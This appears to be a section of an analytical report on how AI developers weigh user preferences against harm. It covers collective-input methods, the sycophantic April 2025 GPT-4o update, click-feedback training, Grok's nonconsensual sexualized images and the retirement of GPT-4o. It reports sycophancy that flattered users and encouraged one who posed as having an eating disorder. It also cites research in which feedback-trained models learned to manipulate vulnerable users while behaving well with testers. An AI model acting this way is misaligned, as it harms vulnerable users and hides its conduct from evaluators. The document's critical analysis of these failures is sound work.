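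The method gives members of a small group more influence without using information about who they are. For the second statement, a member of the group of 100 who switches to "agree" raises the product nine times as much as a member of the group of 900. The method is still anonymous in May's sense, because the groups come from the votes. If two people swapped all their ballots, they would also swap groups, and the scores would be the same. The method breaks neutrality, because a statement needs far more than half the votes to be included, so far fewer than half can keep it out.

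Group-aware consensus protects small groups, but it doesn't measure how much their members care. The first statement may mildly annoy the 80 people in the smaller group who don't agree with it, or it may seriously harm them, but the score is 0.18 either way. It would also be 0.18 if all 80 had voted "pass", because the formula uses only the rate of agreement.

A minority must also be large and distinct enough to form its own cluster. If the 5 seriously harmed users in the 100-user example voted like everyone else on most statements, Polis would put them in a larger group, where they would count as 5 people out of many. A group with its own cluster can exploit the formula by withholding support. If all 100 members of the smaller group refused to support the second statement, overall agreement would fall only from 60% to 54%, but the product would fall from 0.36 to zero.

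These weaknesses may have made little difference in the 2023 experiment, because the participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points, which would be a split of about 87 to 13 if nobody had passed.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper that compares AI alignment with legal interpretation, criticizes the procedure as a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose govern the model even when it serves people who rejected them. Group-aware consensus is stricter than a majority vote, but a statement could still qualify even if more than a quarter of one group didn't support it.

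### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English.

Participants judged example answers and did not vote on the rules. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and produced four answers to each. Every participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. Giving participants equal influence would require correcting for how many prompts each person ranked.

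OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure partly reflects how this model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. The average also doesn't show whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated among particular people.

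The company tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher could draw subtler conclusions, and in one conversation inferred that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this.

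OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing some and rejecting others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a commercial summary of OpenAI's post, describes one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording clarified that this meant content for a broad or unspecified audience, whichever politician or party it concerned. The content still must not exploit the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them.

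Many participants also wanted the model to produce political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI declined, citing the risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

In both cases, participants could not see all the possible harm from the individual answers they ranked. OpenAI notes that they considered erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. Its reviewers added those considerations afterward, which introduced something like stakes weighting into a process that had started with equal votes.

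This is a reasonable way to account for people whom a survey leaves out, but it gave the company the final say. The reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against safety, product changes already under way and practical limits on deployment. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### Public input in later revisions

OpenAI had sought opinions on the Spec before this survey. In February 2025, it said it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input.

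Panels' influence on the versions since August 2025 is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, and lists feedback forms, public critiques and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" as the sources. These give people influence in different ways, since a panel's organizers choose whom to invite, while people decide for themselves whether to fill in a form or publish a critique. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

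On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company invited comments on the new text's values and trade-offs. Neither that report nor CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions a panel that helped write the text or establishes whether public input influenced it.

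The revision also reduced the number of questions that need a collective answer. According to Infobae, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because it wants the model to adapt to each user's preferences, language and culture. If each user can have a different tone, users don't need to vote on one. However, someone still has to decide which questions are matters of style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the company also cut sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he considers more than stylistic preferences.

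### Choosing raters by lottery

Counting panel members equally does nothing for people missing from the panel. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) shows that a group's makeup can change the model trained on its feedback. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on feedback from a mostly Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a mostly Republican one. The copies diverged in all three model families tested, and the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback tended to choose answers with relatively more support among Democrats. The size of the gap varied, and the researchers deliberately used a stronger contrast between audiences than they expect in today's AI markets.

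Organizers of citizens' assemblies address this problem with sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, apply the same method to training data. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers and gave details about themselves. It provided 57,750 usable comparisons from 1,394 raters.

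The researchers set quotas to match US adults on seven characteristics: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The lottery picks panels of 145 people that meet the quotas. Of the lotteries that could do this, the researchers chose the one that maximizes the smallest individual chance of selection, then the second smallest, and so on.

They tested two ways of using the lottery. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone's comparisons and weights each rater by their chance of selection. If Lᵢ is the average training penalty on rater i's comparisons and wᵢ is that rater's chance of selection, the Soft Panel minimizes:

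Loss = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Because L is an average, someone who made 200 comparisons has no more influence than someone with the same chance of selection who made 20. Sana and colleagues call this "one person, one voice". They also prove that the Soft Panel's loss equals the Hard Panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw.

The weights can still differ widely between raters. Suppose a pool contains 80 younger and 20 older people, the population is half younger and half older, and the panel has 20 seats, so each group gets 10. Each younger rater has a 10 in 80 chance of a seat and each older rater has a 10 in 20 chance, which gives the older raters four times the weight. This breaks anonymity among the raters to treat members of the population equally. The extra weight makes up for the shortage of older people in the pool and doesn't depend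 on whether older people have more at stake.

To test the methods, the researchers trained small models from Meta's Llama family and asked them 3,000 questions based on the rules from Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the rules. The results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Comparison | How often the first model won |
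|---|---|
| Hard Panel against all raters, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel against PRISM's own US sample | 57.6% |
| Soft Panel against all raters, unweighted | 52.0% |

The order was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the gap between the Soft Panel and the unweighted model was wider for the larger model. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback moves a model toward the values of a representative public.

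The gap between the two panel methods makes that conclusion less certain. Both give each kind of person the same weight on average, so if representativeness explained the Hard Panel's success, the Soft Panel should have done nearly as well. The Hard Panel may have benefited from a lucky draw, since the main experiment used only one panel. Or training repeatedly on a tenth of the data may have changed the model in some other way. The researchers partly checked for this by shortening the training so that the models changed by similar amounts, and the methods still ranked in the same order.

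The Soft Panel's training weighted raters equally, however many comparisons each had made, and also adjusted for demographics to match the population. The unweighted model had neither correction, so the experiment can't show how much of the Soft Panel's small gain came from each.

The panel was also an imperfect stand-in for the US public. It matched Americans on the seven characteristics to within 4.4 percentage points, but only 56 of its 145 members came from the study's US group. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are a rough proxy for values and that an AI judge can have its own biases.

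None of the quotas reflects how much a model's behavior affects someone. If 1% of the population had suffered serious harm from a chatbot, a representative panel of 145 would include one or two of those people on average, each with one vote.

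## Many approving users against serious harm to a few

A representative panel has a known chance of including people whom a chatbot has harmed, whereas clicks on a rating button come only from people who choose to click. In April 2025, OpenAI relied partly on such clicks when it released a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on users in A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly.

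OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a vaguer warning. In that account, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers worried more about tone and style. But employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries recalled a Slack channel that the team had set up to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that could have settled whether the model was sycophantic.

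OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and the doubts of a few employees who had tested the model. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called wrong. The employees had no more at stake than anyone else, but their view deserved extra weight because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. Neither headcount nor stakes weighting takes that knowledge into account.

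The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot was telling them they were geniuses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode, also describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received encouragement. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback that took about a day.

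The vocal minority who complained were right about a fault that the A/B tests had missed. But they were mostly annoyed or amused, and there is no sign that they were the people in most danger.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. It gave the reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an example, and thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further and call the heavy weight on exchanges that users liked "the culprit". OpenAI's account includes no results from training the model without the click signal, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from clicks.

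The rollback also left part of the problem in place. OpenAI returned to a late March version called GG, which chief executive Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

### Why clicks miss rare and severe harm

A click records whether a user liked an answer, but not how the answer affected them. A user who enjoys a compliment and a user whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed can both click thumbs-up, and each click counts once.

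Suppose one million people use a new version of a chatbot, and each rates it once. It gives 999,000 of them 1 unit of mild pleasure, and they all approve. It does 2,000 units of harm, on the same scale, to each of the other 1,000, but 600 of them approve anyway and 400 object.

| Group | People | Approvals minus objections | Change in each life | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly pleased | 999,000 | 999,000 | +1 | +999,000 |
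| Seriously harmed | 1,000 | 200 | −2,000 | −2,000,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 999,200 | −1.001 on average | −1,001,000 |

The new version has an approval rate of 99.96% and leaves the average user about 1 unit worse off. The approval rate would be the same if the harm were ten times as great.

A small trial makes the harm even harder to notice. A test on 5,000 users would include about 5 of the people at risk. Even if all 5 switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, approval would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. If the usual approval rate were 80%, chance would typically move the result of a trial this size by about 0.6 points. The developer would need about 1.3 million ratings of each version for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation in the difference between their approval rates.

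Giving the harmed users' clicks more weight would make matters worse, because their approvals outnumber their objections by 200. A weight of 2,000 per person would add 400,000 units in favor of the version that is harming them. The developer needs evidence about whether the version helps or harms these people, and by how much.

Studies of real conversations suggest that people sometimes approve of answers that put them at risk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to believe something false, hand a moral judgment over to the chatbot, or let it make a personal decision for them. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

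In Claude's user-feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said the words weren't their own. A rating given when the draft appeared would not have reflected that regret. But the study mostly measured potential harm, since transcripts rarely show what happened afterward. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to a chatbot.

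Even written praise can be a warning. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these emails were among the first signs of trouble.

Usage figures can mislead in the same way. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused their problems, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Either way, a developer who measures success by daily visits gives the most credit for the users who, on average, are doing worst.

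Training on clicks can also teach a model to treat vulnerable people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A tester who is not vulnerable would see only the appropriate behavior. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in deployed products.

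### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT in a given week. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users. The last column shows how much less often an updated GPT-5 gave undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations, as judged by clinicians.

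| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Reduction in undesired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, because its hundreds of millions of users will include many people who were already ill.

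OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably. Suppose 7 in 10,000 users had signs of psychosis, and a detection system correctly classified 99% of people with signs and 99% of people without them. For every 10,000 users, it would flag about 7 correctly and 100 by mistake. OpenAI has not reported that its system has this error rate, but false positives are a problem in any search for rare conditions. The risk could also extend beyond people with visible signs. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking and therefore more vulnerable to constant validation.

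The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to HH, which was the default version for only a few days.

OpenAI updated its default model on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. It estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common. For future releases, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

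These tests in effect give a small group of users much more weight. People with signs of psychosis or mania make up 0.07% of all users, so bad results for them would barely change an overall average, but would be clear in a test made up entirely of such conversations. Clinicians also judged the answers, so a user's approval did not decide whether an answer was good.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The tests measured the quality of answers, and OpenAI has not shown that fewer people came to harm as a result. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University did judge GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although GPT-5 could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

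### What safeguards cost other users

Safeguards can make a chatbot less pleasant for people who don't need them. Someone in no danger may feel lectured when advised to take a break or talk to a friend. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend.

These complaints matter if a developer adds up everyone's benefit. In the invented example, preventing the harm would save 2 million units. If the safeguard made the chatbot worse for each of the other 999,000 users by slightly more than 2 units, the total loss would exceed the gain. A safeguard that changed only the conversations in which it detected a problem would not affect most people, but the 100 people flagged by mistake in the previous calculation would still receive answers meant for somebody else.

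Some users who complain may be among those the safeguards are meant to protect. Someone who says they miss the old model as a friend could just prefer a warmer tone, or could have the kind of attachment that OpenAI had started to measure. A developer can't tell which from the complaint alone.

By mid-October, OpenAI was ready to make ChatGPT warmer again. Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users gained a choice of personalities, including candid, quirky and friendly. That month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

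Letting users choose the AI's tone reduces conflict between them, but it does less for someone who is drawn to a tone that harms them. Safeguards for that person have to work whichever tone they choose.

### The people in Grok's images

The people in the previous examples could at least press a feedback button. In early 2026, Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X, harmed people who had no part in the conversation. A feature introduced on December 29, 2025, let X users edit photographs of real people by typing a short request, such as to put someone in a bikini. Many users asked Grok to undress women, and some of the images showed children.

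Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between December 29 and January 9. The center classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualized images of women.

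AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a different measure and found that 53% of more than 20,000 images contained people in minimal clothing, 81% of whom appeared to be women. None of these figures is a count of people harmed, because one person may appear in many images and some may have consented. But they do show that the problem went well beyond a few unusual requests.

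Feedback from Grok's users could not have measured the harm. A user who asked for such an image and got it had a reason to approve, while the person in the photograph had no answer to rate and might not have known the image existed. Weighting feedback by stakes can't correct this, because the people harmed gave no feedback to weight. Someone has to represent them another way, such as by estimating the harm to them or giving them a right to refuse.

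The pressure to change Grok came from the public, regulators and victims. On January 9, X limited the feature to paying users. This let fewer people make the images but gave the people in them no say. On January 14, xAI announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026) reports that the restriction covered all users, including paying ones. The company also planned to block some image generation where it was illegal.

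The restrictions did not fully work at first. The standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images after January 14. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters also found Grok making sexualized images even when users said the person had not consented.

Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. By October it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. It could not investigate how the standalone app created illegal images, because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots. After discussions with Ofcom, xAI (now SpaceXAI) nevertheless blocked the app from generating or displaying images of real people in revealing clothing. The company later prevented users in the United Kingdom from making or viewing pornographic images with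 the app.

The European Union already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, which should have led X to consider people who never use Grok. But Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's three annual reports did not mention Grok as a risk, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She questions whether adding new laws is better than enforcing the existing ones. The European Commission's investigation of X was still open when she wrote in December 2026.

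Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that developers must also include adequate technical safeguards before putting a system on the EU market. The Brussels Times reports in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The person in the image now has a formal way to object, and the requester's approval does not affect whether the system is legal.

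### A larger weight or a fixed limit

OpenAI's two statements about the April update imply different ways to treat serious harm. In the first, the company planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This keeps harm and pleasure in the same total, so enough pleasure can still outweigh the harm. In the invented example, the new version loses by 1,001,000 units. If it gave each of the 999,000 other users 3 units of pleasure instead of 1, it would win by 997,000, even though the same 1,000 people would suffer just as much.

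In the second statement, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behavior should be "launch-blocking", even when A/B tests look good. This is closer to a fixed limit, which no number of approvals can override. For example, a limit of 1 seriously harmed user in 10,000 would block the new version, which harms 1 in 1,000. OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. It now planned to let sycophancy and other faults in ordinary conversations block a launch too.

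The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends something like a limit on adding up benefits across people in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment that gives him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones suffers. A developer who decided by adding up benefits would have to leave Jones there if the audience were large enough.

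Limits also need less information, because the developer doesn't have to measure the harm of a delusion and the pleasure of a compliment on the same scale. The developer only has to decide which harms are serious enough to limit and have a way to detect them. A limit doesn't depend on feedback from the people harmed, so it can protect those who approve of what is harming them and those who never use the product. But a limit on sycophancy would have done little in April 2025, because OpenAI had no test for it.

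No developer could meet a ban on any risk of serious harm. Even after the October update, GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines in only 91% of a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to an automated test. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will come to harm under any version, so the limit has to apply to the rate of harm. At 800 million users, a rate of 1 in 10,000 is still 80,000 people. Whether that is too many depends partly on what everyone else would lose under a stricter limit. The developer therefore has to weigh benefits against harms when setting the limit, even if it refuses to do so at each launch.

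A developer may also find that every option exceeds the limit. In April 2025, both HH and the version that replaced it were sycophantic. A safeguard can cause harm too, if a distressed person finds the chatbot cold and stops confiding in anyone. When the limit rules out every option, the developer has to compare how many people each one would harm and how badly.

This difficulty is smaller for Grok's images. A fixed limit suits that case because a system can refuse to undress a real person who hasn't consented without harming any legitimate interest of the user. But sycophancy is a matter of degree, and a tone that encourages one person's delusion may comfort somebody else. A developer could still set strict limits on failures that clinicians can identify, such as confirming a delusion or encouraging self-harm, and weigh benefits against harms when choosing among the versions that stay within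 them.

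## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT after OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update that had made it flatter people. Over the next ten months, OpenAI removed the model twice, and a small group of users who said they depended on it protested each time. Their protests got the model restored in August 2025 but not in February 2026.

### From the GPT-5 launch to the final shutdown

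On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. According to release notes quoted by Willison (2025), ChatGPT would open users' old conversations in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison points out that OpenAI allowed no transition period. On Reddit, several users called GPT-5 "sterile" and "much worse".

Within days, Altman announced that Plus subscribers could choose GPT-4o again. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*, he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of the model's qualities. He did not promise to keep the model, and said OpenAI "will watch usage". Free users did not get it back, Mint reports.

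In late September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could move a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model from the one the user had selected. GPT-4o's supporters objected that they were no longer getting the model they had chosen. At a livestreamed question session in October, their questions about GPT-4o crowded out every other subject. Altman replied that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that he also promised to keep it available to paying adults.

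On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now had the qualities users had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Wall Street Journal reported another reason, according to The Decoder. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to push users toward safer alternatives.

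The public and private reasons require different evidence. Having few users is a good reason to retire a model if the resources it uses would help more people elsewhere. If the model endangers some of its users, a developer might be right to retire it even if half of all users chose it every day. In its notice, OpenAI defended the decision mainly by headcount and did not mention danger, so its critics mostly argued about headcount.

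OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. A few days later, it also withdrew the developer version that most closely matched the one in ChatGPT, though older versions remained available to developers. On February 28, a little over thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and brought hundreds of paper cranes, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

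In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's parameters, which would let anyone with suitable computers run it, or at least to promise not to delete them. QbitAI reported in October that OpenAI had not responded. By then, OpenAI had set October 23 as the end date for the earliest developer version. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a small technology site, gives January 14, 2027, as the date GPT-4o leaves the developer service altogether.

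### What 0.1% of users means

OpenAI did not define "users" or say how many people its percentage represented, so press estimates differ by a factor of eight. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, gives about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency* gives 800,000, which is 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

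The larger figure, 800,000, applies a daily share to a weekly total. If 100,000 people chose GPT-4o on an average day, between 100,000 and 700,000 chose it at some point in a week, depending on how many used it on more than one day. So 800,000 is too high if the estimate of 100 million daily users is right. It would be correct if OpenAI had divided each day's GPT-4o users by its weekly users, but the more natural reading is that it divided them by that day's users.

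Neither estimate measures how popular the model was among people who could select it, which free users had not been able to do since August. The share among paying users is 0.1% divided by the proportion of daily users who pay. OpenAI's notice doesn't give that proportion, so the last three rows of the table use invented values for it.

| People counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 0.1% of 100 million | 100,000 people a day |
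| Weekly users | 0.1% of 800 million | 800,000 people |
| Daily users able to choose, if 5% pay | 0.1% ÷ 5% | 2% |
| Daily users able to choose, if 10% pay | 0.1% ÷ 10% | 1% |
| Daily users able to choose, if 20% pay | 0.1% ÷ 20% | 0.5% |

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "denominator inflation" for counting hundreds of millions of people who had no access to the model. The criticism is fair about popularity, although even 2% is a small minority. The movement also says that OpenAI kept the number low by rerouting conversations and not fixing faults in the old model. OpenAI hasn't explained how it counted conversations that began with GPT-4o and continued with another model, so outsiders can't tell how much rerouting affected the figure.

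The right denominator depends on the question. A developer that wants to know how many people would lose something needs only a count. If it wants to know whether the model appealed to those who had a choice, it should divide by the number of paying users. If it is deciding whether retiring the model does more good than harm, it has to include everyone who might gain, including free users if the retirement frees engineers to improve the models they use. OpenAI cited this benefit, saying that retirement would let it focus on the models most people use.

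The 99.9% of users who did not choose GPT-4o on a given day had not voted to remove it, and many had probably never thought about it. Under headcount weighting, indifferent people count as zero, so the model's users could win despite being only one in a thousand. But if everyone else gained even slightly from its retirement, each would count as much as someone who lost a companion, and the model's users would lose 999 to 1. The result therefore depends on whether the benefit to everyone else is tiny or zero, which is very hard to establish.

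Adding up benefits avoids this problem. Let s be the share of people who use the old model, L the loss to each of them if it goes, and b the benefit to everyone else. Retirement increases total benefit if

(1 − s) × b > s × L

With s at 0.1%, retirement would be a mistake only if each GPT-4o user lost more than 999 times as much as each other user gained. Such a ratio is conceivable, because the other users might gain an improvement too small for most to notice, while some GPT-4o users said they were losing what kept them alive. Using the 2% figure would lower the ratio to 49, but only because it leaves out free users' benefits.

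### How many people protested

The main petition to keep GPT-4o dates from April 2025, several months before OpenAI first removed the model. It had more than 13,000 signatures on February 2, 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and 21,900 soon after the retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). By October 11 it had 23,930. About 2,000 people signed in those last nearly eight months, compared with almost 9,000 in the few weeks around the retirement. Support may have run out, or people may have stopped seeing any point in signing.

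Those 23,930 signatures equal 0.003% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 24% of the estimated 100,000 people who chose GPT-4o each day. The 24% isn't a participation rate, because some signatories may have stopped using the model or never used it. Still, if even half of them were daily users, an unusually large share of the model's daily users would have signed.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts each. A developer who measured the protest by counting posts would overstate the number of protesters almost tenfold and give the most weight to whoever posted most. The number of accounts is also an imperfect measure, since one person can run several and many people who missed the model never posted.

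The posts are more useful as a record of what people had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Both appeared in 6% of posts, and most posts fitted none of Lai's categories. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another wrote about a persona named Rui, who they believed did not exist on any other model.

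Over the longer period, Wu found that among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative, and 29% mentioned users' rights. A post could count toward two reasons. Posts that made a demand were slightly more likely to ask OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions (46%) than to ask for the model itself (42%). Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts and has only partly checked its accuracy. Five models and one human agreed moderately well on the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, but Wu has not yet tested the classification of demands this way.

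The way OpenAI removed the model seems to have been a grievance in itself. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. The 52% comes from only 31 posts, and Lai treats it as suggestive. The movement nevertheless claims in a press release that her analysis "proves" the uprising was mathematically predictable and that people deprived of choice were twice as likely to join it. Lai compared the wording of posts by people who were already using the hashtag, so her data can't show who joined or why.

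### An intense minority and an indifferent majority

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority feels passionately about a question and the majority barely cares. He found no satisfactory way to build an exception to majority rule into a constitution. Nobody can directly observe how strongly another person feels, and the usual protections for minorities don't depend on how strongly their members feel. Equal representation in the US Senate, for example, gives people in small states extra power whether or not they care about an issue.

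Willmoore Kendall and George Carey replied in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968). They put more faith in a political process that reveals intensity than in finding a rule. Representatives who deal with one another over many issues learn how strongly each side feels about each issue. A prudent majority then holds back on issues it cares little about when getting its way would provoke serious resistance.

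OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 resembles this. The company learned that some users cared far more than it had realized, and it brought GPT-4o back, which put only a modest burden on everyone else. But ChatGPT users have no representatives to bargain for them. The indifferent majority took no part in the exchange, so nobody had to say what other users would give up, and OpenAI heard from the users who complained most loudly.

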